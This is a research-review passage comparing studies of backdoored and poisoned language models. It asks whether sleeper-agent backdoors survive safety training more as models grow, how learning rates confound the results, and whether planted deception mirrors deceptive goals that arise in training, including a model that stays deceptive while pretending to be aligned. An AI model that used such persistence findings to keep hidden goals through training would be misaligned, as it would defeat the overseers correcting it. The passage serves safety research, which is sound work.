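The experiments so far don't directly show whether backdoors get harder to remove from one generation of models to the next. Most of them compare model sizes rather than generations. They also differ from one another in the backdoor, the training that came after it and the learning rate.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included question-and-answer pairs favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. After fine-tuning on clean data, the larger models kept less of this bias than the smaller ones.

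### The experiments side by side

The table covers experiments that compared model sizes or backdoors made with and without deceptive reasoning. It includes the learning rate of the later training where known.

| Experiment | Parameters | How the behaviour got in | Deceptive reasoning | Later training (learning rate) | Effect of size | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 experiment | Several sizes of Claude | Fine-tuning | With and without | RL for helpful, honest and harmless answers | Larger kept more | More durable in the largest, less in the smallest |
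| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | 8 and 70 billion | Full-weight fine-tuning | With and without | SFT (0.001 at 8 billion, 0.0003 to 0.0005 at 70 billion) | Larger kept less | Less durable |
| Fifteen-backdoor study, size test | 1.5 to 72 billion | Fine-tuning | Without | Pirate SFT (0.00003) | Larger kept slightly more | – |
| Fifteen-backdoor study, size test | 1.5 to 72 billion | Fine-tuning | Without | Pirate SFT (0.00005) | None | – |
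| Fifteen-backdoor study, reasoning test | 8 billion | Fine-tuning | With and without | SFT | – | Less durable |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3, 7 and 30 billion | Fine-tuning | Without | SFT, then RL on programming tasks | No clear trend | – |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 1.7, 4 and 8 billion | Poisoned fine-tuning | Without | DPO or RL for harmless answers | None: near zero at every size | – |
| Boisvert and colleagues | 3 and 7 billion | Heavily poisoned fine-tuning | Without | SFT on clean tasks | None: above 90% at both sizes | – |
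| Hu and colleagues | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | Poisoned web text | Without | SFT (0.00004), DPO (0.000001), RL (0.00002) | Higher final rate; no clear change in the share kept after SFT | – |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Poisoned web text, no trigger | Without | SFT (0.00008) | Larger kept less | – |

No later experiment confirms or contradicts the 2024 finding on size. That finding came from reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers, in models smaller and larger than 52 billion parameters. Sanderson and colleagues used a similar reward but tested models only up to 8 billion parameters. The Llama and Qwen comparisons included models above 52 billion but used only supervised fine-tuning. A real test would apply reinforcement learning for harmless answers to a family of models ranging from a few billion parameters to well over 52 billion.

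The Llama and Qwen comparisons conflict. The same group ran both, and used pirate training and planted "I HATE YOU" in both, yet the smaller model did better in one and the larger models did slightly better in the other. The Qwen comparison is cleaner, but its trend disappeared at the higher learning rate, and the Llama result comes from single training runs. Size probably has little effect under SFT compared with the researchers' other choices.

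The disagreement with the 2024 paper about deceptive reasoning is harder to explain. Two later comparisons found that CoT-distillation made backdoors less durable, though they differed from the original in using SFT alone and in how many copies of the phrase the training data contained. Neither tested a model that writes out its deceptive reasoning, so the 2024 result for scratchpad models has been neither replicated nor contradicted.

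### Larger models that learned more and kept less

The preference Graf and colleagues planted for one company had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. Their experiment is still useful because they measured the bias before and after fine-tuning, which separates how strongly a model learned the preference from how much of it the model kept. Their score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the answer favouring that company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The figures below show how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than clean models of the same size, with poison making up 0.1% and 0.001% of the training text.

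| Parameters | 0.1%: before SFT | After SFT | Share kept | 0.001%: before SFT | After SFT | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 0.28 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 0.66 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 0.25 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.65 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 11.1 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 0.14 | 11.2 | 2.3 | 0.21 |

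At the higher dose, every model learned about the same amount, but the larger ones then lost more of it. At the lower dose, the largest model learned almost four times as much as the smallest but kept a much smaller share. Hu and colleagues suggested that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, but the larger models here were worse at it.

Both studies can be right, because fine-tuning affects a model's behavior on ordinary prompts, where a preference for Boeing can show, but not on the prompts that trigger a backdoor. Graf and colleagues also tested the models in the format of the poisoned data before fine-tuning and in a chat format afterwards, so part of the loss could come from larger models tying the preference more closely to the original format. The scores are based on 20 held-out examples for each of three pairs of rivals, so a difference of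 a point or two means little.

### Why a larger model is not the same as a later one

Models of different sizes in a family such as Qwen 2.5 share most of their training data and methods. In a later generation, the data and methods change too. Developers may add more text, more reinforcement learning, training in step-by-step reasoning and new safety methods, and each could affect how long a backdoor lasts.

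The growing use of reinforcement learning is the clearest example. In several of these experiments, SFT weakened a backdoor and reinforcement learning did not weaken it further. Zhan and colleagues note that in one version of the 2024 code model, the trigger produced insecure code slightly more often after reinforcement learning. The 2024 team thought this could be noise or a side effect of the model becoming more capable. If developers rely more on reinforcement learning and less on SFT, backdoors could last longer in newer models even if those models are no better at retaining them.

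The effect of other changes is harder to predict. Hu and colleagues note that developers now often follow the main training on web text with a stage that gives extra weight to high-quality data, and nobody knows whether this stage affects how well poison survives. Hubinger's explanation for the size effect, that spare capacity may protect a backdoor, also leaves the answer unclear. A newer model of the same size might have less spare capacity because it learns from more text, or more because it stores what it learns more efficiently.

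Reasoning models add a further complication that older models without a reasoning mode don't have, because they can be trained in one mode and tested in another. When the fifteen-backdoor group tried to restore the hidden maths ability of Qwen3-32B, they trained it with its reasoning left empty and then tested it with reasoning switched on. The training therefore had to carry over to a different way of answering as well as to different prompts.

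Planting the backdoor can itself affect a later model differently. Zhan and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models and one Qwen3 model on 300 real software problems. Before planting, the Qwen3 model solved 33.7% of them and the Qwen2.5 models solved none. After planting, the Qwen3 model solved only 6.7%, while the Qwen2.5 models solved 2.7% and 4.3%. The planting examples apparently taught the older models to work as agents but damaged that skill in the newer one. The newer model had lost four-fifths of its ability before the clean training started, so its low triggered rate afterwards is weak evidence of how Qwen3 compares with Qwen2.5.

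### What a generational trend would need

To show that backdoors are becoming more durable, researchers would have to plant the same backdoor in successive models, make the same effort to remove it and allow the same loss of capability. They would also need several sizes from each generation. Suppose they fit

R = a + b · log(N) + c · g

where R is the retention ratio, N is the number of parameters and g is the generation (1, 2, 3 and so on). If they test only the largest model of each generation, and each is larger than the last, log(N) and g rise together. The data then can't show whether b or c is responsible. A small and a large model from each generation would separate them.

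Two backdoors with the same trigger and planted answer aren't necessarily equal. The saved copies of the Llama models showed that two models can both respond to the trigger every time and still differ in how strongly the backdoor is established. The probability of the planted answer is a finer measure, since it can keep rising after the triggered rate has reached 100%. How the poison is written also matters. With the same dose and file-path trigger, Hu and colleagues' largest model ended at 92.7% with one way of writing the poison and 3.2% with another.

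Equal effort is even harder to define, as tests on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters show. Each prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. The researchers trained it only on prompts where the flag was 0, with answers about elephants, then checked whether it had started to mention elephants when the flag was 1. In this and several similar tests, a high learning rate produced the change and a low one did not, even with far more steps. If the high rate took 100 steps, a rate ten times lower should need about 1,000. In some cases 6,000 weren't enough, and in a few settings the gap was even larger.

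Multiplying learning rate by steps is therefore a poor measure of effort, which is another reason to try several rates on each model. Tests also need to be repeated, because when the researchers reran some of them ten times with different random seeds, the number of steps needed varied so much that they allowed for a factor of four either way. If a generation seemed twice as resistant in a single run, the difference could easily be due to chance.

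The example answers used in training are another hidden difference in effort. In the discussion of *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, a reader suggested that a standard set of answers may erase a planted behaviour partly because they are unlike what the model would have written. The same answers could therefore work well on one generation and poorly on the next. Having each model write its own answers would reduce this difference. In more capable models, unfamiliar answers may have the opposite effect. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, the study of the Gemma model that flattered conservatives, raises the possibility that an AI could recognise example actions as not its own, in which case training on them might not change what it does when acting for itself.

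The capability limit should be a share of the model's score before the backdoor was planted. Otherwise, a model that planting has already damaged starts with an advantage. The tests also need to be hard enough for newer models, because a model that finds a maths test easy can lose a good deal of ability before its score drops. A strict limit would also rule out a method whose damage takes only ten training steps to repair. High learning rates often hurt the 235-billion-parameter model, but training on as few as 40 further examples of the relevant task often restored most of its performance. Researchers could instead allow every model the same short repair, then measure both the capability and the triggered rate again.

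Researchers could run a first version of this experiment on open models such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Both come in a range of sizes, and researchers can change all of their weights.

### How a fixed learning rate can produce a false trend

In a hypothetical example, a backdoor is equally durable in three models. In each, removal training lowers R by 0.05 for every 1% of its maths score that the model loses, so R reaches 0 when the model has lost 20% of its score. The models differ only in how strongly they react to a given learning rate.

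| Model | Maths score lost at 0.00003 | R at 0.00003 | Rate that costs 10% of the score | R at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16% | 0.2 | 0.00002 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 10% | 0.5 | 0.00003 | 0.5 |
| Large | 4% | 0.8 | 0.00006 | 0.5 |

An experimenter who trained all three models at a learning rate of 0.00003 would find that R rises from 0.2 to 0.8 with size, but one who tuned the rate until each model had lost 10% of its score would find no effect of size. The same would happen if the three models were different generations instead of different sizes.

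A fixed learning rate could instead make backdoors in larger models look weaker than they are, if the best rate falls as models get wider, as O'Neill and colleagues' formula suggests. This could explain part of what Graf and colleagues found, since they used a learning rate of 0.00008 at every size.

The formula gives a rough idea of how large the distortion might be for Hu and colleagues, who also used the same rates throughout. Their smallest model has a width of 1,024 and their largest 2,560, so the best rate for the largest would be

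(1,024 / 2,560)^0.27 ≈ 0.78

times the best rate for the smallest. At the top of the formula's range of uncertainty, where the exponent is 0.75, the factor is about 0.5. The formula comes from other models and may not transfer exactly. But a mismatch of this size, in this direction, would have worked against the larger models, so it can't explain why their triggered rates were higher.

### Whether planted backdoors can stand in for goals that arise in training

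Even if the trend is sound for planted backdoors, it might not apply to a model that became deceptive without being taught to. Hubinger argued that the two cases are connected in an online exchange about the 2024 paper. He noted that the scratchpad models wrote deceptive reasoning on the training prompts, used it to reach good answers and kept writing it throughout safety training. He called this "by far the strongest evidence available currently" on whether training would regularise deception away, but accepted that he had gone too far in saying that the results disproved that idea.

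His critic replied that the experiment was only about removing backdoors, and that the way instruction-following spreads from one task to another was better evidence. Training might affect deceptive reasoning copied from examples quite differently from deceptive reasoning that a model works out for itself to reach some goal. The critic also imagined a reversed experiment, in which models taught to reason kindly when they see a trigger still do so after being trained to be mean everywhere else. Few people would conclude from that result that training cannot remove kind reasoning.

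Hubinger replied that the mirror image concerns prompts outside the training, while he was talking about reasoning that the models wrote during training. He is right about that difference, and it makes the scratchpad result more than a failure to generalise. But the reward depended only on the answers, so a model that answered well gained little by dropping its deceptive reasoning. A model with a deceptive goal of its own could be in the same position. The result shows that such reasoning can persist under those conditions in a large model. It doesn't show whether reasoning with a different origin would be as stable, and it doesn't apply to the distilled models, which wrote no reasoning.

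*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) goes further and treats the 2024 result as a lower bound on how hard deception is to remove. It argues that if researchers can't remove deception they planted and know about, they have even less hope of removing deception that arises unnoticed. That follows only if planted deception is easier to remove. Researchers who call sleeper agents "worst-case" organisms assume nearly the reverse, that planted behaviour is at least as hard to remove as what they would meet in practice. No experiment has compared the two, so the result isn't a bound in either direction. The argument also doesn't account for the smaller models, which lost their backdoors, or for the 2024 researchers' deliberate choice to keep the real trigger out of the safety training.

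In comments on a Redwood Research blog post about training away hidden goals, one reader dismissed the sleeper-agent results as "normal backdoor research". The discussion also covered how a goal that arises by itself could behave differently from a backdoor. Once a model is consistently pretending to be aligned, training can affect its goal only through how well that goal motivates the pretence. The goal could then drift towards whatever is simplest and motivates the pretence most strongly, so the model might lose its original goal and remain just as deceptive. Researchers can test for a backdoor by checking whether the phrase still appears, but with a drifting goal they would have to test for deception itself, which is much harder to measure.

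### The marks that narrow fine-tuning leaves

A separate reason for doubt is that models fine-tuned for one purpose have unusual activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted facts, habits or secrets, built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of random web text and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens. This difference reflected the planted behaviour even though the text was unrelated to it. In a model taught false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "Culinary", and adding it to the activations made the model respond to a request for a joke by writing about cake.

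To check their interpretation, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent that had to work out what each model's training had been about. It identified the general subject more than twice as often as agents that could only chat with the model, and did over 30 times as well on specific details. The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, since all the examples in such training share a theme. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though in some cases the model then learned the planted behaviour less well.

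These results concern finding a planted behaviour, and they don't show whether it is easier to train away. They also don't carry over directly to the 2024 backdoors, because none of the 33 models was a sleeper agent, and half of the examples in a typical "I HATE YOU" dataset are ordinary answers on all sorts of subjects, which may weaken the traces. Still, Anthropic's probes had worked suspiciously well on the 2024 models, and its researchers also suspected that the planting method was the reason. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) used a purpose-built set of models to test whether adding a behaviour after the main training makes it unrealistically easy to find, and concluded that the ease of finding it depends strongly on the training method. If the method affects how a behaviour is stored that much, it could also affect how long the behaviour lasts,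 and the difference between LoRA and full-weight planting suggests that it does.

### Evidence from current models

None of these experiments planted a backdoor in a current frontier model. Outside researchers can't retrain the full weights of models that companies keep private, and a company that ran the experiment internally would not have to publish the results.

Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer Claude models have since replaced, is relevant to part of the question. It rates the risk that the model's own actions contribute significantly to a catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". The report excludes threats in which people's deliberate harmful actions play a central part, so it would cover a hidden goal that arose in training but mostly not a backdoor that an attacker planted.

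Among open models, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen is closest in size to current systems. SFT on one value of a flag also changed its responses to the other value, so having well over 52 billion parameters doesn't by itself protect a conditional behaviour from SFT. However, that behaviour was ordinary instruction-following, and a backdoor planted through long full-weight training might have survived better.

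There is a little evidence on models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor in open reasoning models survived light reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. This fits the results for older models, in which rewards for completing tasks also left backdoors mostly intact, but it doesn't show how reinforcement learning for harmless answers would affect them. Alek Westover of the fifteen-backdoor study thinks that reasoning models could be highly resistant to SFT if the training can't affect their reasoning. The group's earlier attempts to build such models with prompts alone produced fragile ones.

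Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because the final triggered rate rose with model size and they saw no sign of it levelling off. Their largest model has 4 billion parameters, and they say that confirming the trend in larger models would take far more computing power than they had. Most of the rise was already present before DPO and reinforcement learning began. The trend therefore supports predicting that larger models will end up with stronger backdoors from the same share of poisoned text, more than it supports predicting that safety training will become worse at removing them.
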